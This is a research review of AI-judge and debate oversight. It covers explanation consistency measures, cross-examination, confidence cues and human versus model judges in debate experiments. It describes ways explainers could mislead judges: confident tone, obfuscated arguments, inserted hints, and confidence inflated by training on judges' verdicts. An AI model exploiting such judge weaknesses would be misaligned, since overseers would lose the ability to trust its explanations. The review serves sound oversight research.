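Longer reasoning does not always stop a judge from accepting a flawed explanation. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions, some of which lacked an essential part. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model filled in the missing part itself, and sometimes it mentioned the problem but still accepted the definition. The researchers selected these cases because they fit this pattern, so the cases don't show that reasoning models do worse overall.

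Human experts can catch inconsistencies that fluent writing conceals. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), members of Poland's National Board of Appeal and other judges assessed models' answers to the board's qualifying exam. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more than 3,500 words, and the judges found contradictions and invented legal provisions in them. One comment on the models' work was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model graded the answers very differently. But the human judges knew the law, and a weak judge would have more trouble recognising an invented provision.

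### Does the explanation support its own answer?

An explanation can be free of contradictions and still not favour its answer over the alternative. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 explaining whether a hotel review is truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 cites the review's very positive language as a reason to call it truthful, but cites the same language as a reason to call it deceptive when it has to defend that answer instead.

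To measure this failure, Zhao and Daumé use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | opposite hypothesis)]

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the weight is the amount the evidence adds to the log-odds. It is positive if the evidence favours the hypothesis, negative if the evidence counts against it, and zero if the evidence does neither.

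Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency (PEX), treats an explanation e as evidence for the model's answer a. One way to calculate it is to compare how likely the model is to write e when defending a and when defending the opposite answer. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, and the product is the probability of the whole text. Because these products depend heavily on length and are hard to estimate reliably, Zhao and Daumé use Bayes' rule to get a more practical version:

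PEX = log-odds of a after reading e − log-odds of a before reading e

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a review is truthful, which is a log-odds of 0.85 in natural logarithms. After it reads an explanation that points to specific details of the room, its probability rises to 95%, or 2.94. The PEX is 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.09. If it instead reads the explanation about positive language and its probability drops to 55%, or 0.20, the PEX is −0.65. The model still rates the review as probably truthful, but the explanation has lowered its confidence in that answer.

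Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if it scores above 2 and inconsistent if it scores below 0. They trained three open models to classify hotel and product reviews, then tested them on such reviews. Depending on the model, 62% to 86% of the explanations scored below 0.

Overconfident models may cause some of these low scores. A classifier that is 99.9% sure of its answer before it reads the explanation and 95% sure afterwards gives a PEX of about −4, although both probabilities are high. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. When Zhao and Daumé ranked the same explanations under different wordings, the rankings correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.6. PEX is therefore better for comparing groups of explanations than for judging a single one.

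They then trained the models to write more consistent explanations. For each review, a model wrote 80 explanations for its own answer, and PEX ranked them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, made the model more likely to write explanations like those at the top. The table shows average PEX before and after this training:

| Model | Hotel reviews | Product reviews |
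|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −5.6 → −0.5 | −6.5 → −3.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | −3.9 → 2.7 | −4.4 → −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3 → 5.1 | −1.7 → 0.1 |

Zhao and Daumé describe these gains as improvements of 43% to 292%, but the percentages are hard to interpret because the starting averages can be close to zero. The 292% improvement is a rise from 1.3 to 5.1. Three of the six averages remained negative.

Another experiment tested whether the new explanations described the models' decisions more accurately. A student model learned to imitate the original model from 10 or 20 reviews, each with the original model's answer and explanation. It then predicted the original model's answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations. Students that had learned from the new, more consistent explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher than students that had learned from the earlier ones. The new explanations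 therefore seem to reveal more about how the model classifies reviews.

Inconsistencies in an explanation don't necessarily show whether a classification is right. The training kept each answer fixed and rewarded the explanation that best supported it, even when the answer was wrong. After training, a judge that looked for explanations that undercut their own answers would find fewer of them, but the model would make just as many mistakes.

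### Refuting the alternative persuades people

Explaining why the other answer is wrong can also make an explanation more persuasive. *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of questions with no single right answer. Nine language models chose the better of two arguments on the same side of an issue, such as whether to ban gambling, and wrote rationales for their choices. Crowd workers then compared the rationales in pairs.

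The most important feature was contrast, meaning that the rationale also included criticism of the rejected argument. Length was second, and novelty, meaning information found in neither argument, was third. Among rationales of similar length, only contrast still distinguished the more persuasive group from the less persuasive one.

Elaraby and colleagues simply prompted Llama2-7B-chat to write two sentences for its choice and two against the alternative. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average persuasiveness rank of its explanations rose from 4.3 to 6.7, where 9 is best. Zhao and Daumé say a faithful explanation must refute the alternative, so a prompt that asks for a refutation can make an explanation look more faithful without changing how the model chose.

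The models that wrote the most persuasive rationales weren't reliably better at choosing the argument people preferred, but the study compared only seven models and could have missed a moderate relationship. It also kept only the cases where every model had picked the preferred argument, so the results don't show how much contrast helps a model defend a poor choice.

### Cross-examining the explainer

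A judge that can ask questions can actively look for contradictions in an explanation. It can work out what the explainer should say next if the explanation is sound, then ask. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) automated this approach in *Cross-Examiner*. Their system breaks a question and an explanation into short statements, looks for statements that connect, and turns them into yes-or-no questions with expected answers. If the explainer's answer differs from the expected one, the system has found an inconsistency.

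One explanation concerned a charity dinner where a Jewish guest donated items for auction and a Sikh guest handed out flyers. Asked "Who is giving?", the model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, then answered that the Sikh guest was the one giving. The system derived four questions from this response. It expected "yes" when asking whether donating items implied giving them, but "no" when asking whether donating items was giving. These expected answers conflicted because the model's explanation conflicted with its answer, so the system had no coherent position to test.

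Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect this kind of mismatch. A judge could have found it more easily by hiding the answer and asking which guest the explanation favoured.

Good questions are also hard to generate. In the best version, 45% of attempts produced a question that could expose a contradiction and had the right expected answer. Another 30% produced no usable question, and the rest produced poor ones. Asking for three questions at once gave worse results than asking for one. The evaluation covered only 20 explanations, and people graded the questions rather than the explainer's replies. We therefore can't tell from it whether explainers contradict themselves more often when they are wrong.

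An explainer that remembers its earlier replies can also adjust its later answers to fit them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) prevents this in cross-examination by having the judge and the debaters question independent copies of each debater that can't communicate with one another. With a language model, deleting the earlier messages before asking is enough. One debater can then write out a long computation, the other can point to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

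Questions provide better evidence when the judge can check the replies against something the explainer doesn't control. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser checking a schedule for conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as one speaker's free hours, and compares the schedule with fixed records. If the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, five different random checks will miss the problem three times out of four, however persuasive the explainer is. A schedule with no conflicts is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to pass all five checks as one with a single violation (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75).

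More checks catch more false claims, but each one also gives the organiser a chance to make a mistake. An organiser who misreads 2% of entries and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict will reject about a third of sound schedules after 20 checks. In the paper's simulations, one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. The questioning model rejected most of the deliberately wrong defences. In ordinary use, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

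### When every copy makes the same mistake

Asking independent copies of a model the same question helps catch errors only if their mistakes differ. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 additional attempts. They measured how well various methods separated these errors from correct answers, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

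A method that checks how much the model's answers vary scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that changed between attempts, but 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors. The second range is low partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors with no variation, while correct answers sometimes vary. Even so, a judge that treats repetition as a sign of truth will accept these repeated errors.

In tests of Qwen and Llama models on science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that changed between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A stronger explainer's remaining errors may therefore be harder to catch by asking the same question again.

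Asking a different model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Combining these with classifiers trained on the first model improved error detection. In one comparison, second models with 3 billion parameters helped a little even though the first model had 7 billion.

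Agreement between models can mislead a judge when they share an error. In *Reasoning Court* (2025), two agents research a question separately and a judge assesses their reasoning. The judge usually resolves disagreements well but rarely overturns an answer that both agents got wrong. It may also support an agent that has done too little research if the agent makes no obvious logical mistake.

### Do the judge's own reasons match people's?

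Judges also give reasons for their verdicts, and a correct verdict can rest on poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rationale consistency" for how closely a judge's reasons match those of human experts. This differs from an explanation's consistency with itself or its answer, since a judge's reasons could be coherent and still omit what the experts noticed.

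GPT-5 first split the experts' written reasons for preferring one chatbot response to another into separate points. The judge then listed five reasons of its own, and another model matched them to the experts' points one to one. For N comparisons,

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (expert points matched / expert points listed)

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B because it named the game and kept to the limit. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters and matched three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but matched none of them. One of its reasons was that B's heading described the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters". The heading was true, but o3-mini could have cited it even if it had been false.

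The two models reached similar accuracy across the whole test, although o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 for consistency. A judge gets no credit for a good reason that the experts didn't mention, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong.

Training judges only to reach correct verdicts made their reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded judges for both the verdict and the reasons, consistency rose to 0.37. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a separate test of judges, was 6 to 9 points higher than with training on verdicts alone. But on creative writing, rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 in the untrained model to 0.25.

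Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. *R-Align* (2026) similarly compares the judge's explanation with an expert's and looks for vague statements, missed errors and invented reasons. Neither method directly tests whether a judge with more humanlike reasons is harder to mislead. The character-counting example suggests that such a judge might be, at least when the experts' reasons involve checking a claim instead of repeating it.

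### Are lies harder to keep consistent than truths?

Cross-examination is appealing if the explainer is lying, because a liar, unlike someone telling the truth, has to work to make each new reply fit the earlier ones and whatever facts the judge can check. An opponent who knows the subject can ask about the weakest parts of the false story. This may be one reason debate helped judges in the experiments with hidden stories, although *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that its human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

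Experience with human liars may not apply to models. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), interrogation works on people, to the extent that it does, because lying tends to make them stressed. A model may have no comparable reaction. Many wrong explanations also aren't lies. A model that mistakenly believes the test for primes stops at 11 is explaining what it believes, so it doesn't have to keep a made-up story consistent.

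A capable explainer may also be able to explain away a contradiction that the judge finds. Suppose a museum was closed on Monday, but a witness says that Anna toured it that day. The conflict disappears if Anna is a curator with a key. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on writing such explanations, with another model judging whether the contradiction was gone. The models had clear limitations, and longer reasoning was associated with less success, but training could improve this skill.

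Even an opposing debater may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that there is a mistake but neither can feasibly locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example where finding the mistake would require factoring a number too large for either debater. A judge could check many steps of such an argument and find nothing wrong.

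True explanations lose more of their advantage if developers train explainers to be consistent. One common method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common answer. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% and others 25%, this method usually rewards the wrong answer and makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most likely answer makes the probability of that answer approach 1, whether or not it is true.

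Experiments have found the same problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training raised agreement while accuracy on new problems collapsed. The model eventually gave nearly the same final answer to every question. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose faster when the model was rewarded for agreement than when it was rewarded for correct answers, but accuracy did not improve as much. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), sampling more varied answers is not enough to fix this, because exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority. If the right answer disappears from the samples, even a perfect judge can't select it.

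A check that the developers didn't train on may still work. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, after long training on majority agreement. On a chemistry problem, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sugar, but its final answer was 0. On a physics problem, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so it received full reward. A judge that compared the answer with the reasoning would have caught the chemistry error without knowing any chemistry, even though the model would have seemed perfectly consistent if asked to repeat its answer.

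## Does stated confidence make an explanation more persuasive?

An explanation usually conveys how confident the explainer is, and a judge that can't check the reasoning may rely on that confidence instead. This makes sense only if the explainer sounds more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose an explainer is right 70% of the time. It states a confidence of 90% for half its answers and 50% for the other half, and is well calibrated at both levels. It therefore states 90% for 64% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is about 3.9, so a judge given the explainer's overall accuracy should raise its confidence in a 90% answer from 70% to 90%. Now suppose the explainer earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its answer. It has no incentive to state 50%, and once it states 90% every time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should stay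 at 70%. A judge that still trusts the stated 90% is overconfident by 20 points.

An explainer's confidence is good evidence when it is calibrated on questions like the one at hand and the explainer has no stake in the verdict. A judge can correct for poor calibration if it knows, for example, that the explainer is right 90% of the time when it says 99% and half the time when it says 80%. A stake in the verdict is harder to correct for, because training can change what the explainer says once judges start to trust it.

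A model can state its confidence in words or as a number, and it also assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. A developer with access to these token probabilities can see how strongly the model favoured its answer, but the judge normally sees only the text.

### People trust long and confident explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with the model's explanation, but no probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

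The researchers scored the models' token probabilities and the participants' confidence estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 and the participants' estimates 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The token probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

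In a second experiment, the models had to open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each explanation came in a long version, a short version and a version with only the answer and this opening phrase. In a pattern that resembles plausibility capture, people's confidence rose with more certain wording and with greater length, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read the long explanations (AUC 0.54) than when they read only the answer and opening phrase (0.57).

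Steyvers and colleagues had chosen the wording regardless of how sure the model was, so participants could learn almost nothing from "I am sure." To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the responses where the phrase happened to match the model's token probabilities. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and participants were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulated honest wording using existing responses, and no model adjusted its own wording.

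Knowing when to doubt the model did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### An assertive tone also sways model judges

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested model judges by rewriting text in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. The judges compared two summaries of the same document and could choose either or declare a tie. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a judge that preferred the assertive summary was usually responding to its tone.

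Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the summaries under three procedures:

- Baseline: the judge picks the better summary and explains its choice in two to four sentences.
- Structured chain of thought (SCoT): the judge does the same, but must evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- Proof-Before-Preference (PBP): the judge first writes notes on the same four criteria, quoting the text that supports each note. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict.

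The main measure, which the researchers call label-anchoring in outcomes, compares the verdicts with and without the assertive rewrite:

anchoring = A / (A + B + T)

A is the rise in the share of verdicts for the assertive summary, B the rise for the other summary and T the rise in ties. A share that falls counts as zero. These are the ranges across the five judges:

| | PBP | Baseline | SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
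| Anchoring | 0.00–0.15 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Rise in verdicts for the assertive summary (A) | 0–2 points | 4–11 points | 8–14 points |
| Explanations that echo the assertive tone | 18–26% | 48–67% | 50–70% |

An anchoring value of 0.96 means that nearly all the movement in verdicts, however small, went towards the assertive summary, not that 96% of verdicts followed the tone. With SCoT, the assertive summary gained at most 14 verdicts in every 100, and the ranges for SCoT and Baseline overlap. The effect is real but much smaller than the anchoring values suggest. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

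PBP judges were the least swayed by the tone, but they also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of pairs when they saw no cues. A judge that always declared a tie would have an anchoring value of zero. Ties can't fully explain the result, though, since SCoT judges declared them in 71% to 84% of pairs and were still the most easily swayed. Because the summaries were nearly identical, the experiment doesn't show whether PBP would help a judge recognise a better answer.

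Tone may also have mattered more because there was no real difference. In JUPE, persuasive rhetoric did not make a plausible explanation measurably more persuasive, perhaps because the judges had specific reasons to respond to.

### Judges find reasons for a verdict that the tone decided

The Baseline and SCoT prompts ask for the verdict first and the explanation second. Because a language model writes in order, the explanation can justify the verdict but not influence it. In about half or more of the explanations under these procedures (one range starts at 48%), judges praised the kind of quality that an assertive tone suggests. Tapwal and colleagues think that a judge rewards certainty and then describes it as "precision". A list of criteria may make this worse, because a judge can credit an assertive tone under the fluency criterion. PBP makes the judge commit to its evidence before it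 gives a verdict.

In another test, the judges compared summaries labelled as the work of a language model or an older summarising program. They first saw the wrong labels, then learned the right ones. After the correction, they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts under Baseline and SCoT, and between 5% and 22% under PBP, although the summaries stayed the same. Some of these reversals may have been a reaction to being corrected. In separate runs, the Baseline judge Mistral-7B chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs with the right labels and all 1,000 with the wrong ones, so the labels themselves can hardly explain why it changed 76% of its verdicts.

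A judge's stated reasons don't reliably reveal such influences. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and found that GPT-4o favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unspecified human. None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested more models and found that they acknowledged such cues only occasionally, on factual questions. To find out whether confidence swayed a judge, a developer has to change the explanation's tone and run the judge again.

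Stated confidence can also sway judges that are able to inspect the work they grade. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted hints about the verdict into the material such judges saw. Hints that stated a conclusion as fact swayed them far more than hints that asked them to check for it, and hints from a supposed expert swayed them most. On four of five datasets, false claims that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than false claims that it had succeeded. Confident criticism may therefore mislead judges more than a confident explanation in the work's favor.

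Newer models are not clearly better at ignoring irrelevant cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests with such cues, including the opinion of a majority and an emotional tone. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These tests didn't vary stated confidence, so they are only indirect evidence of its effect.

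### Token probabilities say something about the reasoning

If the wording is unreliable, a developer could give the judge the token probabilities instead. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) examined whether these probabilities indicate good reasoning in a debate. One copy of GPT-4o mini, the Constructor, argued that an essay deserved a score in a certain range, and another, the Auditor, challenged the argument. GPT-5 mini then rated how well each had followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence. It also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence.

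Higher token probabilities were only weakly correlated with better ratings, averaging 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. The probabilities were better at detecting critical failures, with an AUC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. The Auditor also used less probable words throughout most of its response. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has more lines of argument to choose from, so a low probability may reflect its role more than any weakness in its reasoning. A judge that directly compared the Constructor's and Auditor's probabilities would then favour the side defending the score.

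These figures are probably too high because, for each rating, the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities, such as averaging over the first or last part of a response, and reported the strongest correlation. They also planned to test whether the probabilities predict correct answers in mathematics and factual questions, but they ran only the essay experiment and reported no link to the essays' true scores. The study is therefore evidence about how good the reasoning looks to another model.

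Steyvers and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer, which did predict correct answers, whereas Keramati and colleagues measured how predictable each word of an argument was. A model can write a fluent defence of an answer to which it assigns a low probability, and every word of that defence may be easy to predict given the answer.

### Debaters grow surer whatever their opponent argues

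Debate should give a model reasons to doubt itself. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions and privately state their chance of winning after each of three speeches. The models gave the first figure before they saw any opposing argument. Since exactly one side wins, calibrated debaters should average 50% in every round, whoever argues better. This makes it possible to measure overconfidence without deciding who won. The table gives the average stated chance of winning, in per cent:

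| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, both told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Two copies, each seeing the other's figure | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished by claiming a more than 75% chance of winning. The models' private estimates were about as high as those they showed their opponents, so they apparently weren't just bluffing. Human college debaters in an earlier study also overestimated their chances, at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise in their confidence to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

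No judge saw these figures, so the experiment doesn't measure persuasion. It also can't show whether the more confident side argued better, because the motions had no right answer and the model jury gave inconsistent verdicts. But both sides usually grow more confident together, so a judge would be wrong to take a debater's growing confidence as a sign that it had answered its opponent.

More recent debates about questions with known answers show that a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of a model debated whether a source text supported certain claims. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with being correct. They were right 62.9% of the time when they stated a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, and about 58% of the time when they stated 0.9 or more.

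*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives a more extreme case. On difficult arithmetic problems, debating copies of Ministral, a small model, reported an average confidence of 98.1% but were right 14.4% of the time. For two of the three models tested, all the debaters in more than half of the teams reported exactly the same confidence, so a judge could not use confidence to choose between them.

### Training a speaker on what its listener believes

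An earlier paper, *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), showed that training can make a model's confidence informative if the reward depends on the truth of the answer as well as the listener's response. It notes that models also sound sure without saying so, by adding details, taking an authoritative tone or inventing a backstory, such as a memory of seeing a film they were asked about at the cinema. Training a model to state accurate confidence percentages would not change these signals.

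In their method, a speaker model writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model reads each response with the answer blanked out, so that it has to go by how the response sounds, and gives a probability of accepting it. The researchers know the right answers and rank the four possible outcomes:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

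Direct preference optimization then trains the speaker towards the responses with better outcomes. A convincing wrong answer ranks last, so training discourages the speaker from sounding sure when it is wrong. The same response would rank first if the reward depended only on acceptance.

When the listener was a model, this training raised the AUC by an average of 20.7 points across three speakers. People also accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model than from an untrained one, and did not reject significantly more right answers. The trained models hedged and said "I don't know" more often when they were likely to be wrong, and used detail and an authoritative tone more often when they were right. Listeners became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a higher d'), whereas more hedging on every answer would only have made them stricter.

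The method needs questions with known answers and a speaker that has some idea of when it is wrong. A speaker that firmly believes a false answer would still sound sure, so the listener would have no warning. The human test used only 100 trivia questions.

### Should a judge weight arguments by stated confidence?

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes debate systems that show each model's confidence to the others, or to a program that weights their claims by it. Weighting makes sense if the developer has a record of how often the explainer was right at each level of confidence, on similar questions and with the same incentives. The judge should then use the recorded accuracy instead of the stated number. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, this would mean trusting a debater slightly less at a stated confidence of 0.95 than at 0.65.

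When two explainers disagree, confidence weights help only if the correct one tends to be more confident. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw confidence scores often did not meet this condition in debates between GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, raised the accuracy of the final answers from 80.1% to 83.5% on one set of exam questions. In other cases, the raw scores worked as well or slightly better.

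Models may not use each other's confidence estimates well, even when the estimates are accurate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that models may ignore each other's confidence or respond to it wrongly, so it trains them both to state their own confidence accurately and to take other models' confidence into account.

A judge should give stated confidence no weight when the explainer defends an assigned answer or reports the same certainty every time. It should also ignore stated confidence when training has rewarded the explainer for winning and nobody has since checked whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence that was reliable can become unreliable if developers train the explainer on the verdicts of a judge that gives weight to confidence. Stating higher confidence then earns more reward, so the explainer will learn to do it for wrong answers too.

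## How do a judge's prior beliefs and overconfidence lead it to err?

A judge may give an explanation too little weight and keep a wrong prior belief that the explanation should have corrected. It may also give an explanation too much weight, picking up a wrong belief from it and then holding that belief too firmly.

The first error can happen even if the judge fully understands the explanation. Suppose an explanation for a true answer has a likelihood ratio of 4. A calibrated judge that gave the answer a 40% chance has prior odds of 2 to 3. The explanation raises them to 8 to 3, or 73%, and the judge accepts the answer. An overconfident judge that gave the same answer a 5% chance has prior odds of 1 to 19. The explanation raises them to only 4 to 19, or 17%, and the judge still rejects the answer. Two such explanations, if independent, would bring the overconfident judge to 46%, so it would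 need a third to accept the answer.

A judge's prior of 5% is right if 5% of the answers it doubts this strongly are true, and overconfident if 40% are. A single case of a judge sticking to its prior therefore can't show that the judge is overconfident.

In the second error, the judge overestimates the likelihood ratio. Suppose a judge assigns a 40% probability to a false answer, then reads an explanation with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The probability should rise to 50%. If the judge treats the ratio as 10, it rises to 87%, and the new belief is then hard to correct with evidence, just as an overconfident prior is.

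### People corrected some wrong beliefs in debate

To tell these errors apart, experimenters must know what the judge believed at the start. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded beliefs before and after each exchange, for 507 people and in more than 75,000 verdicts by language models. Their 100 questions cover ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and images of black holes.

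On the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they thought humans had ever built an aircraft that could fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The first statement is true, but someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the second. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but didn't have experts check them.

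Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement, before answering again. A third group read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Each person took part only once. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
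|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

Of the three changes in accuracy, only the rise with debate on the same question is statistically significant (p < .05 after correcting for multiple tests). Consultancy changed more people's answers than debate did, but the changes were almost evenly split between improvements and errors. Converted to counts, 16 people went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, compared with 19 and 4 in debate. Rahman and colleagues found much the same pattern with claims about COVID-19.

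The debate group also started well below chance, so it had more wrong answers to correct, but that explains only part of the gain. If the 23 people who changed their answers had done so at random, about 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 away from it. A direct comparison of the two protocols is less convincing because final accuracy differed by only nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

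Prior beliefs had less influence after debate, but they still had some. Among people with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after debate on the same question. Among people with the true one, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change is significant on its own. In every condition, people who started with the false general belief were still less accurate than chance at the end.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, since final accuracy was almost the same in the two debate groups. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and the 58.4% accuracy is not significantly above chance, so the benefit could carry over fully or hardly at all.

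### Confidence can rise without accuracy

Consultancy also made people more overconfident. Their confidence rose significantly, by 16 points, while their accuracy stayed about the same. If the confidence scores are read as percentages, people were overconfident by 6 points before consultancy and by 25 points after it. Debate reduced overconfidence from 17 points to 10. These overconfidence figures are rough because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a score of 50 didn't necessarily mean a 50% chance.

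After a debate, however, confidence did help to identify the better verdicts. Carro and colleagues pooled people from the debate and group-discussion conditions and kept only the verdicts above a certain confidence:

| Minimum confidence | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3% |
| 75 | 74.0% |
| 85 | 75.0% |

A developer could use a confidence threshold to decide which verdicts need a second look. Only 27.6% of the verdicts meet a threshold of 85. The people who gave them were right three times out of four, so even the most confident judges were probably overconfident.

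If strong priors make judges hard to correct, people who start out unsure should gain more from a debate. They gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more, depending on the cut-off between low and high confidence, but the difference wasn't significant at any cut-off. The topics may also have been too obscure for many people to hold strong beliefs about them.

### Models had less to gain

Models had mixed results when they judged the same debates. In the first round of tests, they started with only their own knowledge. The counts below are converted from percentages and are shown alongside people's results on the same question. Each debate appears twice, once with each side first.

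| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |

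Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain is significant. Claude's loss is not significant, but its accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that drop is significant.

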